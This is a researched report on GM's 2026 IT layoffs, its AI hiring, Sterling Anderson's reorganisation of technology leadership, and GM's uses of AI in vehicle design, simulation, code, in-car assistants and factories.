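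One opening can also look like two. In May, General Motors was advertising for a "Senior Cloud Engineer" to work on self-driving systems, and by June it was using the same reference number for a "Senior Platform Engineer". Built In, another jobs site, marks its *Senior Platform Engineer* listing as "Reposted".

The biggest problem in comparing the openings with the cuts is that GM's "Information Technology" label seems to include jobs outside the IT department and leave out some IT jobs. In June, the latest jobs on GM's *Information Technology* careers page included developers for a simulation platform and a manager to evaluate self-driving software. One page of GM's *Jobs* listings had eight positions under "Information Technology", including robotics and machine learning jobs. Only one of the eight, a developer of manufacturing software, looks like a job in the IT department. Three jobs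 with "IT" in their titles, for GM's defence business, were listed under "Software and Services Group" instead.

The 83 openings may therefore include many vehicle software jobs and leave out some real IT ones. CBT News described GM's open IT roles as "dozens" of positions in AI, motorsports and autonomous vehicles. At least the last two have little to do with running a carmaker's internal systems.

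### Hiring after May

GM kept recruiting after the layoffs. General Motors' *Jobs* page listed 765 openings across the whole company on 30 April, 815 on 23 May and 847 by 15 June, an increase of about 11% in six and a half weeks. These totals include factory, marketing and finance jobs, so they don't measure IT hiring.

In June, General Motors was advertising a job in Austin, which it labeled as IT, building AI agents for software developers, and a data engineering job in Austin and Warren. By August, it was looking for a manager for AI products on its internal platforms, and a senior data engineer to work on agents and automation, also in Austin and Warren. It was still advertising the Senior AI Software Engineer job in September.

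Some of these were probably new openings. GM seems to number its vacancies in order through the year. The ads from 6 February, 19 March and 14 April have numbers ending in 01691, 05735 and 06937. The Lead and Senior AI Software Engineer jobs have numbers just under 16,000, which GM would have reached in about August at the average pace of those months. If that estimate is right, GM opened jobs for AI developers in internal IT about three months after it laid off IT staff. This is better evidence of a skills swap than the 83 openings, although a few ads aren't enough to show how large it was.

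In September GM also announced a Seattle office. Schlosser (2026) reported in *General Motors to open downtown Seattle office to bring together remote technical talent* that the 43,000-square-foot space would house staff from IT, self-driving, digital products and other teams. The office was meant to bring existing remote employees together, so it doesn't by itself mean new IT jobs.

It is unclear how many IT jobs GM had open from October to December, or how many people it hired into the department during the year.

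### Could the laid-off workers apply?

Experience was the main barrier for laid-off workers seeking these jobs. The ads were public, and many of the jobs were in Austin and Warren, where the cuts were reportedly concentrated. GM offered no relocation benefits for the AI Agent Engineer job, so it presumably expected to find applicants who already lived near one of those cities.

| Job | Experience required | Base pay | Location |
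|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Engineer | 3 to 7+ years | not stated | Austin, Warren |
| Senior Data Engineer | 5+ years | $125,000 to $168,650 | Austin |
| Lead AI Software Engineer | 7+ years | $163,000 to $250,000 in California | Austin, Warren, Mountain View |
| Staff AI Engineer | 8+ years | $171,700 to $220,500 | Austin, Warren |
| Staff Software Engineer, Cloud Platform | 8+ years | $184,100 to $275,450 | Austin, Warren, Mountain View |
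| Staff Data Engineer | 8 to 10+ years | $160,000 to $211,950 | Austin |
| Senior AI Software Engineer | 10+ years | $202,000 to $310,000 in California | Austin, Warren, Mountain View |
| Agentic Data Engineer | 12+ years | $248,300 to $315,000 | Austin |

All of these jobs required years of work experience. A long-serving GM programmer could have met that requirement, but most of the jobs also called for practical experience with AI systems. The Senior Data Engineer job was the most obvious exception. Someone who had spent a career answering support calls would have had little chance at any of them.

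In its statement on the day, GM offered neither retraining nor other jobs at the company. The severance package included help from an outplacement firm, which suggests GM expected most people to find work elsewhere. By contrast, when GM closed the Chandler centre in 2023, it said publicly that staff could apply for other GM jobs. It is unclear whether the workers laid off in May 2026 got priority for GM's openings, or whether GM rehired any of them.

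All eight jobs in the table were closed to applicants who needed GM to sponsor their immigration, so these ads don't support the claim in The Truth About Cars' *GM Firing Hundreds While Bringing In Foreign Workers* that GM was often filling jobs in the same fields as the ones it cut with workers from abroad. GM may have brought in foreign workers for other jobs.

### Hiring or retraining

In *GM's Mary Barra is "not going anywhere"*, an Axios interview published on 2 December, Muller (2026) reported that GM's chief executive regretted not recruiting experienced software engineers more aggressively. GM had at first relied on employees whose expertise was in other areas. Barra was discussing the targets GM had missed for electric vehicles, self-driving and software, not the IT layoffs.

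*GM puts out the help wanted sign for tech workers* (Carmody, 2020) reported that GM planned to add 3,000 technical workers by early 2021, including software engineers for electric and self-driving vehicles. GM had made some effort to recruit, so Barra's regret must be about how experienced the recruits were, or how hard and how early GM looked for them.

Her experience is a reason to be cautious about retraining. A course of a few weeks can teach a programmer to build an agent, but not the judgement that comes from running one for thousands of employees and dealing with its failures. If a company needs that judgement now, hiring someone who has it is quicker. An experienced engineer can also stop a team from building the wrong thing, which may be worth more than the engineer's own code.

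Still, the comparison with IT is loose, because Barra described moving people from other fields into software. Many of the laid-off IT workers presumably already wrote software or worked with data, so they would have had less to learn. The tools are also new. LangChain, a toolkit for building AI applications that appears in several of the ads, dates from 2022, so an engineer with ten years' experience must have learned it on the job. GM's own programmers could have done the same.

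Outside hires would also have to learn what GM's data means. For the Staff AI Engineer job, GM wanted people who understood how the meaning of business data affects whether an AI system's answers are correct. Someone who knows AI but not GM's warranty codes could build a system that gives fluent but wrong answers. The laid-off data scientist made much the same point to CNBC.

Severance strengthens the case for retraining. If the six months of severance for the longest-serving workers meant six months' salary, GM could have used the same money to pay them to study full-time for half a year. Some would have failed to reach the standard, and GM would then have owed them severance as well. But the risk looks reasonable for a programmer or data analyst who was already learning to use AI, especially since GM was advertising a data engineering job that required no AI experience.

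GM planned to train some of the staff it kept. The Agentic Data Engineer would coach other engineers and help with internal training, and GM preferred applicants for Senior AI Software Engineer who had run workshops on AI tools.

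## How did Sterling Anderson's arrival change who runs technology at GM?

Sterling Anderson joined GM as chief product officer in June 2025. By the end of the year, he was in charge of the hardware and software of GM's vehicles, and three senior technology executives had left. Some news reports later linked this reorganisation to the IT layoffs. The link is weak, because GM seems to have moved the IT department under Barra rather than Anderson, and no published source shows that he ordered the cuts.

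### Anderson's career and his new post

Anderson has a master's degree and a doctorate in robotics from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where he developed a semi-autonomous safety system for vehicles. He then advised companies on product development at the consultancy McKinsey. At Tesla, he led the design and launch of the Model X, an electric SUV, and later the team that delivered Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. GM's short biography, *Sterling Anderson*, lists no job running a company's internal computer systems.

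In 2017 he co-founded Aurora Innovation, which develops self-driving trucks, and became its chief product officer. He left soon after Aurora began running driverless trucks commercially between Houston and Dallas. The company disclosed his departure in a regulatory filing a week before the news of his GM job, according to Transport Topics' *GM Hires Aurora Co-Founder Sterling Anderson*.

GM announced Anderson's appointment on 12 May 2025, almost exactly a year before the IT layoffs. He would start on 2 June and report to GM's president, Mark Reuss. GM put him in charge of the "end-to-end product lifecycle" of its petrol and electric vehicles, including hardware, software, services and user experience (GM, 2025). This would make one executive responsible for a car from its first design to the software updates it gets after it is sold.

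No one below Reuss had been in charge of all of that before. In the spring of 2025, GM's *Leadership Team* page listed separate senior vice presidents for product programmes, for batteries and propulsion, and for software engineering. The engineers choosing a car's computer and the programmers writing for it had no shared boss at that level to settle disagreements. Reuss said the new post would bring "tighter integration between software and hardware" and shorter development cycles.

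GM published two versions of the announcement, which differ on where Anderson would work. In the version for investors, GM (2025) wrote that he would work in Mountain View, California. In the version on its news site, GM wrote that he would travel between Mountain View and the Global Technical Center in Warren. GM may have changed the wording out of concern for how people in Detroit would react.

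That November, WardsAuto reported that Anderson led more than 20,000 people. If all of them were salaried, they made up about 29% of GM's salaried workforce. His organisation was more than three times the size of the IT department.

### The merger of software and product

Although Anderson's post covered software from the start, the software teams at first kept their own leaders. Michael Abbott, the former Apple executive who had set up Software & Services, left in 2024 for health reasons. That June, GM (2024) promoted two other Apple veterans, Dave Richardson and Baris Cetinok, to run it together. Richardson led the engineers who built the software, and Cetinok led product management, which decided what the software should do and when to release it.

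On 31 October 2025, GM said it was combining "vehicle software engineering and Global Product under one organization", led by Anderson, who already ran Global Product. GM wanted to develop technology faster for "our customers and the company", according to its statement in *GM software head exits after organizational shuffle* (Schwab, 2025). WardsAuto later dated the announcement to 4 November, but Schwab's *Detroit News* report shows that GM had made it by 31 October.

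There is a good engineering case for the merger. A car's software depends on its chips, sensors and wiring, and engineers usually have to settle on the hardware years before the car goes on sale. If the hardware team saves money by choosing a slower chip, the software team may have to drop a feature. Separate leaders would each have a reason to protect their own budget, so it helps to have one leader who can weigh the saving against the feature. GM was also planning a new central computer for its vehicles in 2028, which made such choices more urgent.

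The merger also left GM more dependent on one executive, who had been there for five months, and without either of the people who had been running its software organisation. EVMagz, a trade site, wrote that the departures led industry analysts to question how well GM could carry out its software and AI strategy. It didn't name the analysts, so it's hard to know how common that view was.

### Three exits in six weeks

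Richardson left on the day GM announced the merger, after about two years at the company. He had joined in September 2023 after 12 years at Apple, where he worked on the infrastructure for iCloud, FaceTime and Siri. GM said he had "elected to step down", and its spokesman Kevin Kelly told WardsAuto that the parting was amicable. GM also told the *Detroit News* that its technology strategy had not changed.

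The timing suggests the decision came quickly, or at least that GM kept it quiet. Nine days earlier, Richardson had appeared on stage with Barra in New York to present GM's plans for self-driving and in-car AI. He may well have chosen to leave, but Anderson had taken over the main part of Richardson's job in the merger.

Barak Turovsky, GM's first chief AI officer, left three weeks later, after eight months in the job. He had worked on language AI at Google and then led AI at the network equipment maker Cisco. According to Autobody News' *GM Appoints First AI Chief; Mitsubishi, Toyota Announce Leadership Changes*, GM hired him in March 2025 to report to Richardson and set the company's AI strategy for everything from self-driving to logistics and factories.

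Sources disagree about Turovsky's last day at GM. Transport Topics' *Barak Turovsky, GM's Head of AI, Leaves Automaker* gives Sunday, 23 November. In a LinkedIn post, Turovsky said he had left GM "as of today" and would take a sabbatical. Estrada, writing for Gizmodo, dated the post to 21 November, which fits better with CIO Dive's report that he posted on a Friday and GM confirmed the news on the Monday.

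GM said Turovsky's exit was part of a plan to put AI "directly into our business and product organizations". It moved his team to manufacturing engineering and did not say whether it would appoint another chief AI officer. Martha Heller, who runs a technology recruitment firm, told CIO Dive that many such exits would happen while companies tried to work out "what a chief AI officer actually is". Her explanation is plausible for GM, where Turovsky had a company-wide role but reported to someone who ran only part of the company.

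Cetinok was the last of the three to leave, on 12 December. He had spent nine years at Apple, working on products such as Apple Pay and Wallet, before joining GM in the same month as Richardson, and he stayed for two years and three months. GM told WardsAuto that it was "integrating product management with engineering" now that hardware and software engineers worked in the same organisation. The new structure had no place for his separate department.

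GM linked the exits of Richardson and Cetinok to the merger under Anderson, and Turovsky's to the spread of AI work across the company. None of its explanations involved the IT department. Turnover among GM's Silicon Valley recruits began before Anderson arrived. JP Clausen, a former Google and Tesla executive, resigned as head of manufacturing in April 2025, just over a year after GM appointed him.

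### The people GM hired

GM kept recruiting from technology companies. Rashed Haq became vice president in charge of its autonomous vehicle organisation. He had led AI and robotics at Cruise, GM's former robotaxi subsidiary, and then was chief technology officer of Diligent Robotics, which makes hospital robots. According to GM's *Rashed Haq*, the Cruise service he helped to launch drove more than five million autonomous miles. GM had closed that service but still wanted his experience for the cars it sells to the public.

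Haq presumably works under Anderson, whose responsibilities include self-driving technology, though GM's profile of Haq doesn't name his manager. News reports also mention that GM hired Behrad Toghi, but it is unclear what his job covered or whether he reported to Anderson.

GM also hired John Anderson, who had been a research scientist at Google for more than 14 years. He joined in July 2025 and became head of AI research. Ed Nightingale, a former vice president at Microsoft Research, arrived in November as vice president of digital products and infrastructure, WardsAuto reported. Nightingale's job is the closest of these appointments to IT, because "infrastructure" can include the computers and networks that office systems share with customer services. But WardsAuto described his work as leading engineering teams that deliver new software, not as running the IT department.

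### Changes outside Anderson's organisation

Alan Wexler, who led corporate strategy and GM's data and analytics teams, retired on 31 October 2025, the same day Richardson left. GM had announced his retirement five weeks earlier in *General Motors Senior VP Alan Wexler to retire* (2025), so it was probably not a reaction to the merger. Zach Kirkman, a finance executive, took over strategy and reported to Barra.

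GM did not say who would take over Wexler's data teams. The two laid-off data workers who told CNBC about recent restructuring may have been on teams that moved when Wexler retired, or they may have worked in IT all along.

Kirkman soon left as well, and Claudia Gast took on most of his duties, according to EVMagz. She joined on 1 March 2026 from the electric carmaker Lucid, where her responsibilities had grown to include IT and AI. GM's list of her duties covers strategy, acquisitions and technology partnerships, but not IT. She reports to Barra on strategy and to Paul Jacobson, the chief financial officer, on the rest, according to GM's *Claudia Gast joins General Motors* (2026).

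Norm de Greve's exit became public on 5 May 2026, six days before the layoffs. He had been GM's marketing chief and then, for only six months, its chief growth officer. The fwdtrek blog post *Norm De Greve Leaves GM, Sigal Cordeiro Takes Over* (2026) reported that Sigal Cordeiro would take over marketing on 1 June. The timing is probably a coincidence, since his job had nothing to do with internal computer systems.

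### Who reported to whom

The table compares the leadership just before Anderson arrived with the position after Cetinok left.

| Area | Spring 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle hardware | Several senior vice presidents | Anderson, reporting to Reuss |
| Vehicle software engineering | Richardson | Anderson |
| Software product management | Cetinok | Combined with engineering under Anderson |
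| Company-wide AI team | Turovsky, reporting to Richardson | Manufacturing engineering |
| IT and cybersecurity | Richardson | Barra, "temporarily" |
| Corporate strategy | Wexler | Kirkman, reporting to Barra |
| Company data and analytics | Wexler | Not announced |

Anderson gained control of everything that goes into a vehicle, but he did not take over all of Richardson's work. Turovsky's old team, the central AI team, went to manufacturing engineering. According to GM (2025), Mike Trevorrow had led manufacturing engineering since early 2024 and kept it when he became head of global manufacturing in June 2025, reporting to Reuss. Unless GM changed Trevorrow's role before November, the AI team ended up outside Anderson's organisation.

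### Did the IT department come under Anderson?

IT was part of Richardson's job before he left. GM's *David Richardson* (2024) lists it among his responsibilities, along with vehicle software, digital products, infrastructure and data. Publicnow (2024), an account of the August 2024 layoffs in Software & Services, also lists IT among them. In 2021 the chief information officer reported directly to Barra, according to Computer Weekly, but that arrangement had probably ended by mid-2024.

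The IT department and the vehicle software teams were still separate organisations, but for a time the same executive was responsible for both.

GM mentioned only vehicle software engineering when it announced what would move to Anderson. In its report on Turovsky's exit, EVMagz wrote that other parts of Richardson's old organisation, including IT and cybersecurity, were temporarily reporting to Barra. EVMagz gave no source for this, and no other outlet seems to have reported it. Still, its account fits GM's announcement and GM's descriptions of Anderson's job, which leave out IT.

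Barra's control of IT was described as "temporary", so it is unclear who ran the department when the layoffs came almost six months later. She could have kept it, passed it to Anderson or given it to someone else, such as the chief financial officer. GM's statement about the merger is some evidence for Anderson, because it promised faster technology for "the company" as well as for customers, and staff use the IT department's systems every day. But the phrase is too vague to establish that IT reported to him.

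GM's annual report for 2025 doesn't settle who managed IT either. It lists IT separately from Product Development, but that is little evidence because it also lists Software & Services separately, even though GM had already moved most of that organisation to Anderson.

So it is unknown who was in charge of IT on 11 May 2026. If EVMagz was right and nothing had changed since November, Barra was the executive directly above the department when GM made the cuts.

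### Did the reorganisation lead to the layoffs?

The case for a link rests mostly on timing and similarity. GM laid off the IT workers five months after Cetinok left. Both times, it removed people from existing technology teams and hired others with AI backgrounds. After replacing its software leaders, GM might reasonably have turned to its internal systems, and a new product chief could have pressed for better tools even if he didn't run the department that supplied them.

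But GM had been cutting IT for years. It announced the closure of the Chandler centre almost two years before Anderson arrived. Anderson was at GM when it announced the closure of Roswell, but Richardson was still in charge of IT. The May layoffs seem to be at least as much a continuation of these cuts as a consequence of the merger.

The October 2025 layoff of CAD engineers in Warren best fits Anderson's authority, because they presumably worked in the organisation he led. But GM attributed the decision to the company, not to him.

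A more specific connection is that GM said in November 2025 it wanted AI skills inside its business and product organisations instead of in one central team. Without that team to rely on, the IT department would need its own people to build AI agents and connect models to office systems. GM's later IT job advertisements match that need quite well. But this would explain the hiring better than the job cuts, and nobody has reported that Anderson decided to break up the central team.

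Bloomberg described the IT cuts as an attempt to trim costs and make room for staff with other technology skills. GM could have had both aims under any product chief. It named no executive in its statement on the cuts, so the evidence supports at most the conclusion that Anderson's reorganisation and the layoffs were part of the same broad effort to change GM's technology staff.

### The succession to Barra

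Anderson may also have more influence at GM than his formal post suggests, because he is a possible successor to Barra. Bloomberg's *GM's Barra Tests Anderson for CEO Job With Car-Tech Mission* (2025) reported on 18 December that he was emerging as a candidate. According to its unnamed sources, GM hired him with the understanding that he would have a good chance of the top job if he brought advanced software and self-driving technology to its cars.

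That is a strong incentive, but it concerns vehicles, and cutting a few hundred IT jobs would do little to prove that Anderson could deliver a self-driving Cadillac. An understanding when he was hired also does not guarantee him the top job, because GM's board chooses the chief executive.

The *Wall Street Journal* reported that by November 2026 GM was working with an executive search firm to find its next CEO and was considering outsiders as well as its own executives. According to Alaniz in *GM Is Quietly Looking For Its Next CEO*, the *Journal*'s sources named Anderson, Jacobson and Reuss as the internal contenders. Jacobson came from Delta Air Lines in 2020. Reuss has worked at GM since 1983, and Anderson reported to him when he joined the company.

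GM has not confirmed that it hired a search firm. Its board reviews succession at least once a year anyway, according to the 2026 proxy statement, which GM sends shareholders before their annual meeting. EconoTimes' *Akerson Says Replacing GM CEO Barra Will Be Tough Amid Industry Change* (2026) reported both points. A search is therefore weaker evidence of an imminent change than the headlines suggested, although paying an outside firm would go beyond a routine review.

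Barra responded in an interview with Muller that Axios published on 2 December 2026, the month of her 65th birthday. "Will I retire someday? Sure, but not now," she said. She called succession planning good governance and said that for five or six years she had been arranging dinners so directors could get to know GM's senior staff. Muller asked her twice whether she had given the board a retirement date, and she declined to answer.

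Barra's reply rules out an immediate departure but not one in 2027. Muller reported that Barra wanted some of her initiatives to be better established before she left, and that her work on electric vehicles, self-driving and connected software was not yet as far along as she wanted. Anderson is responsible for all three areas, so when she retires may depend partly on his performance.

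## What does GM use AI for?

GM uses AI to design vehicles, write their software, talk to drivers and run parts of its factories. The best-documented uses are in vehicle development, which Anderson oversees. Nearly all the figures come from GM, and outsiders have had little chance to check them.

### From sketch to animation

A GM car still starts as a drawing, which designers can now develop with AI. *How GM's designers use AI to accelerate their creative vision* (GM, 2026) describes how the designer Daniel Shapiro fed a few hand-drawn views of a futuristic Chevrolet into an AI tool and prompted it for a series of images and a short animation. Shapiro said an animation like this would once have taken several teams several months, and that one designer can now make it in less than a day.

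An image model has learned from a huge number of pictures what surfaces, reflections and shadows usually look like, so it can fill in what a sketch leaves out. GM's tools also set up the virtual cameras and lighting, which used to take days of manual work.

The result illustrates a car but isn't a design for one, because an image model can draw a car without leaving room for the front wheels to turn, and the body it draws in one frame may not quite match the next. Shapiro said designers were "often working against" the AI to get what they wanted. They still refine the surfaces themselves and make clay models. AI therefore shortens the time it takes to show colleagues an idea, which is only a small part of the time it takes to develop a car.

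Bryan Styles, who runs design innovation at GM, told the *Detroit News* that the aim was to "augment and accelerate, versus replace" workers (Ballentine, in *GM is using AI to design vehicles. Here's what that means*). But if one designer can do what several teams used to do, GM can ask for more animations or employ fewer people to make them. Shapiro described doing more, saying he could explore many more ideas. It is unclear whether GM also employs fewer people to make animations.

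### The virtual wind tunnel

Air resistance, or drag, accounts for much of the energy a car uses at highway speed. The force is F = ½ρv²CA, where ρ is the density of the air, v is the car's speed, A is the area of its front and C is the drag coefficient, a number that depends on the car's shape. Designers mostly work on lowering C, which lets an electric car go further on the same battery, or as far on a smaller and cheaper one.

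Engineers usually estimate C with computational fluid dynamics (CFD). The software divides the air around a digital car into millions of small cells and repeatedly calculates how the air in each cell pushes on its neighbours until it has the flow around the whole body. This is accurate but slow. At GM, designers would release a surface to the engineers and get an answer days or weeks later, by which time they had often changed the surface.

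GM's research department built an AI model to give a quick estimate instead. The team ran CFD on a set of car shapes, recorded the drag of each one, and trained the model on these examples until its predictions came close to the CFD results. The model can then predict the drag of a new shape without calculating the airflow cell by cell. GM still runs the slow calculations, but it does them in advance and reuses the results for every later design.

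Rene Strauss, who heads GM's virtual engineering work, said a full cycle between design and engineering used to take about two weeks. With the new tool, a designer and an aerodynamicist can sit at the same screen, change the roofline and see the effect in about a minute.

Anderson gave a different comparison at GM Forward, the company's annual technology event, on 21 October 2026. He said aerodynamic testing that used to take 60 hours now takes 60 seconds (Feder, 2026, *GM Just Laid Out Its Entire Future*). If those 60 hours were the computing part of Strauss's two weeks, computing took only about 18% of the time, and the rest was presumably people waiting for one another. So the biggest benefit may be that both people can now see the result in the same meeting.

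### Structural checks

GM applies the same idea to body strength. In *IEEE Spectrum*'s *General Motors is cutting its development cycles in half*, Anderson said a structural engineer can see in about one minute, down from 15 hours, how a design change might affect the finished vehicle. *How GM's AI and virtual labs are rewriting the vehicle development playbook* (GM, 2026) gives a separate figure for roof-crush analysis, which predicts how a roof will bend under a heavy load.

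| Task | Before | With AI | Times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerodynamic test | 60 hours | 60 seconds | 3,600 |
| Structural check of a design change | 15 hours | about 1 minute | about 900 |
| Roof-crush analysis | 8 to 40 hours | under 5 minutes | at least 96 to 480 |

These figures compare one run of the trained model with one full simulation. They exclude the time GM spent on the training examples and any full simulation that engineers run afterwards to check the model's answer. They are still believable, because a trained model does far less arithmetic than a full simulation.

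GM isn't the only carmaker working this way. Siemens describes training a neural network to stand in for simulations at Hyundai, and says this cut one optimisation process from weeks to minutes. Siemens sells simulation software, so it has an interest in presenting a flattering example.

### Where the models can go wrong

"The model is only as good as the training data," said Scott Parrish, whose team built the virtual wind tunnel. GM trained the model on CFD results, so it can at best match CFD. If the simulations are wrong about the air swirling behind a wheel, the model will reproduce the error.

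A model that predicts drag is also likely to do worse on unusual shapes. If it has learned from hundreds of SUVs, it can estimate the drag of another SUV by roughly interpolating between them. For a low sports car with an odd tail, it would have to extrapolate beyond those examples, and it may still give a precise number. Crashes are even harder to predict, because a slightly thinner piece of steel may bend a little more or may suddenly buckle in a different place. A model whose predictions change only slightly with small design changes can miss that buckling.

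When designers use the model to search for the best shape, they may pick one whose drag it underestimates, and this becomes more likely as they try more shapes. Suppose 1,000 shapes all have a true drag coefficient of 0.300, and the model's independent random errors have a standard deviation of 0.005. The lowest predicted coefficient will be about 0.284, even though that shape is no better than the others. Teams usually address this by running the few best candidates through full CFD and then a real wind tunnel.

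The errors matter less when a designer compares two nearly identical rooflines, because the model will probably misjudge both in the same direction. GM's example of two people adjusting a car at one screen is therefore a sensible use of the tool. GM hasn't published the model's error rates, so it is hard to judge how far engineers can trust it for other work.

GM wrote that physical testing "remains essential", though it can be more targeted. US carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the regulator can buy a car and crash it to check. A real crash test can also reveal problems nobody put in the simulation, such as a weak weld. In an earlier GM project on electric motors and their controls, simulation halved physical testing on a dynamometer, according to *General Motors Cuts Testing Time in Half by Simulating E-Drive System* by MathWorks, which sold GM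 the software.

### Can GM develop a car in two years?

GM wants to use these tools to cut the time it takes to develop a vehicle to about two years, from what its executives say is now four to five. Business Insider put the industry standard at four to six years in an interview with Anderson that the blog newscontroller (2026) copied. The pressure to speed up comes largely from China, where, according to the *IEEE Spectrum* article, rivals need two years or less.

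Faster simulation can't halve the development cycle by itself. If a car takes 54 months to develop and its engineers spend a third of that time running simulations or waiting for them, eliminating that time would still leave 36 months. GM would still have to make the tools that stamp the body panels, get parts from suppliers, drive prototypes through a winter and prepare a factory.

The other savings would have to come from doing these jobs at the same time. GM compares its old process to a relay race, with each team waiting for the one before. Now it wants designers, software teams and factory engineers to work from one digital model of the car. For example, factory staff can use virtual reality headsets to practise an assembly step before a prototype exists, and ask for changes while they are still cheap to make. Working this way depends on management at least as much as on AI. If a team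 starts early and the design later changes, it may have to redo the work.

GM's new battery is the most detailed example so far. GM simulated more than 300,000 designs before building a cell, and went from the first concept of the pack to formal approval in one month, according to *GM simulated 300,000 EV battery designs* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The simulations took 300 million hours of processor time, or about 1,000 hours per design. An AI model that answers in a minute would need far less, so much of the work was probably conventional large-scale simulation. GM shortened the computer work, but most of the physical work is still to come, and the battery won't reach volume production until 2028.

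There are other reasons to doubt that AI is the decisive factor. Business Insider reported that GM developed the Hummer EV in 20 months, and that truck went on sale in 2021, before most current AI tools existed. Goettlicher and Trecapelli (2007) wrote that virtual engineering played a key role in raising efficiency at GM Europe by more than 50% over five years. Nearly two decades later, GM still described its development cycle as four to five years long. Earlier gains from simulation may have gone into making cars more complex rather than developing them faster.

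Anderson arrived in June 2025, so no car that GM started after that could have completed a two-year cycle by the end of 2026. Paul Waatti, an analyst at the research firm AutoPacific, told Feder that GM has historically struggled with execution. Two years looks achievable for some vehicles, especially those that reuse a platform and a battery, but GM hasn't yet shown that it can do this routinely.

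### The 90% of code

On a call with investors thirteen days before the IT layoffs, Barra said of GM's self-driving work, "Nearly 90% of the code written by our autonomy team is generated by AI" (quoted in Jalopnik's *Almost 90% Of GM's Next-Gen Super Cruise Code Is AI-Generated*). She and Jacobson held the call on 28 April 2026, according to a notice from GM (2026).

Barra was referring only to the code that one team writes now. The Next Web reported this as nearly 90% of the code for GM's self-driving software, which would also include code the team wrote in earlier years. The 24/7 Wall St. article *GM's CEO* correctly limited the figure to the autonomy team and noted that the code was not yet in customers' cars. But its headline, that humans no longer coded self-driving cars, was an overstatement.

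It's unclear how GM calculated the share. It may have counted lines of code or completed changes, and it may have included lines that engineers later rewrote. These methods could give very different numbers. Programs also contain a lot of routine code, such as tests and code that passes data between parts, so AI could reach a high percentage by writing all of that while engineers wrote the hardest tenth.

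Writing code is only part of an engineer's job, so the share of code AI writes is larger than the share of work it saves. If an engineer spends 30% of the week writing code and AI does 90% of that, it frees at most 27% of the week, and some of the time saved goes into checking what the AI wrote. The engineer still has to decide what the program should do, investigate failures and judge whether a change is safe.

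The figure's omissions matter even more for self-driving cars, because much of how the car drives isn't written as code. GM's system learns largely through self-play, in which copies of the software control the merging car and the surrounding traffic in a simulator. The code sets up the training, but the system learns from practice when to brake for someone cutting in. So you can't tell much about how well the car drives from whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

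GM relies on simulation to test the result, but its figures for simulated driving are hard to compare. In April, Barra said GM could simulate about 100 years of human driving a day. That would be about 1.35 million miles, since an American driver covers roughly 13,500 miles a year. In October, GM put the total at more than 3 billion simulated miles a day, over 2,000 times as many. GM may have expanded the simulator enormously in those six months, or it may have begun to count every simulated car on the road. It also drives about one million real test miles a month.

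Jalopnik thought that 90% was a lot for software that lives depend on, and hoped that qualified people were reviewing it. It compared the figure with a study's estimate that 29% of US code produced by 2025 had substantial AI support. That estimate covers programmers of every kind, and coding tools have improved quickly since then, so the gap doesn't show that GM was reckless. How well the code is reviewed and tested matters more than whether a person or AI wrote it.

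### Gemini and GM's own assistant

Drivers of GM cars use AI most directly through Gemini, Google's AI assistant. GM announced it on the same day as Barra's call, as a standalone upgrade for cars from the 2022 model year onwards that have Google's software built in. It replaces Google Assistant and arrives over the internet, according to The Next Web's *GM brings Google Gemini to four million vehicles*. About four million cars in the United States could get it.

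The older assistant worked best with short, set commands. Gemini can handle a longer request in ordinary speech, such as finding a café on the route and telling a friend when the driver will arrive. It works with navigation, messages, email and media, but Gadget Hacks' *Google Gemini AI in Cars* pointed out that the rollout did not extend to how the car itself operates.

GM has since begun releasing Gemini abroad. *Carros da GM começam a receber IA do Google* (Cassita, 2026) reports that a gradual release in Portuguese began for Chevrolets in Brazil at the end of October 2026. In November, Periódico Zócalo's *GM integra la IA Gemini en sus autos en México* reported that updates had also begun in Mexico, for cars from 2023 onwards.

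GM is also building its own assistant, the OnStar AI Assistant, which it wants to use alongside Gemini (Walford (2026), in *GM to Build It's Own AI in-Dash Assistant*). GM is giving it detailed information about the vehicle, so a driver can ask what a warning sound meant, or say that it's getting warm and have the car lower the temperature. If the assistant can't answer, it will connect the driver to a human OnStar adviser.

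In late October the assistant was still "coming soon". A GM spokesperson told Dnistran, in *GM's OnStar AI Assistant Debuts In The 2027 Cadillac Lyriq*, that it would reach the 2027 Cadillac Lyriq first, through a software update, followed by the 2027 GMC Sierra and Chevrolet Silverado. Anderson told Lichtenberg that a team of four once got a voice prototype running in a Lyriq about 30 days after he asked for it. GM had first presented its plan for the assistant in October 2025, so getting it ready for customers took at least a year.

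### The 2028 computer and eyes-off driving

A modern car can contain 80 to 100 or more small computers, each controlling something like the brakes or windows. Suppliers often write the software for their own parts, which makes it hard to add a feature that involves several parts. Starting in 2028, GM plans to move most of these computers' work to one liquid-cooled central computer with processors such as Nvidia's Thor.

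GM (2025) explained the design in *GM unveils centralized vehicle computing platform for electric and gas vehicles*. Three hubs, each serving one zone of the car, will collect signals from nearby sensors and translate them into a common format. The central computer will make the decisions and send commands back through the hubs. GM could then switch to a different supplier's camera without rewriting the main software, and use the same programs in petrol and electric cars. GM promises up to 35 times more computing power for AI, which would help self-driving software interpret images from many cameras within the milliseconds it has.

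The most ambitious feature planned for this computer is eyes-off driving. Today's Super Cruise requires drivers to keep watching the road, but the new system would let them look away. Its software would have to be much more reliable, because GM could no longer count on an attentive driver to notice hazards or correct mistakes.

GM plans to introduce both in 2028 on an updated Cadillac Escalade IQ, an electric SUV. Eyes-off driving will work only on highways at first. In May, The Next Web reported that GM had suspended work on the updated Escalade IQ as part of its retreat from electric vehicles, but in October GM still named it as the first model to get the system. After that, GM wants to offer the system on petrol-powered full-size SUVs and light-duty pickups, followed by crossovers. It has given no date for these, according to Walford (2026), in *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM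 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*.

By April 2026, GM had begun supervised tests on public roads in California and Michigan. In October it announced that it was testing pre-production vehicles on closed tracks, EconoTimes (2026) reported. The road tests could have used older cars fitted with the new sensors, so the move to closed tracks was not necessarily a step backwards. In late 2026, no customer had either the computer or eyes-off driving, and GM had more than a year of testing left.

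### Robots at Factory Zero

GM also uses AI in its plants. It says its PlantBrAIn software has moved battery packs through assembly 30% faster, Lichtenberg reported. About 50 robots at Factory Zero, GM's electric vehicle plant in Detroit, caused more argument in 2026 than any of its other factory technology.

The machines are collaborative robots, or cobots. They move with less force than ordinary factory robots and stop when they touch something, so they can share a workstation with a person. Ordinary robots work behind a fence because they could injure anyone in their way. The cobots at Factory Zero, made by the Japanese company Fanuc, attach body panels and other parts.

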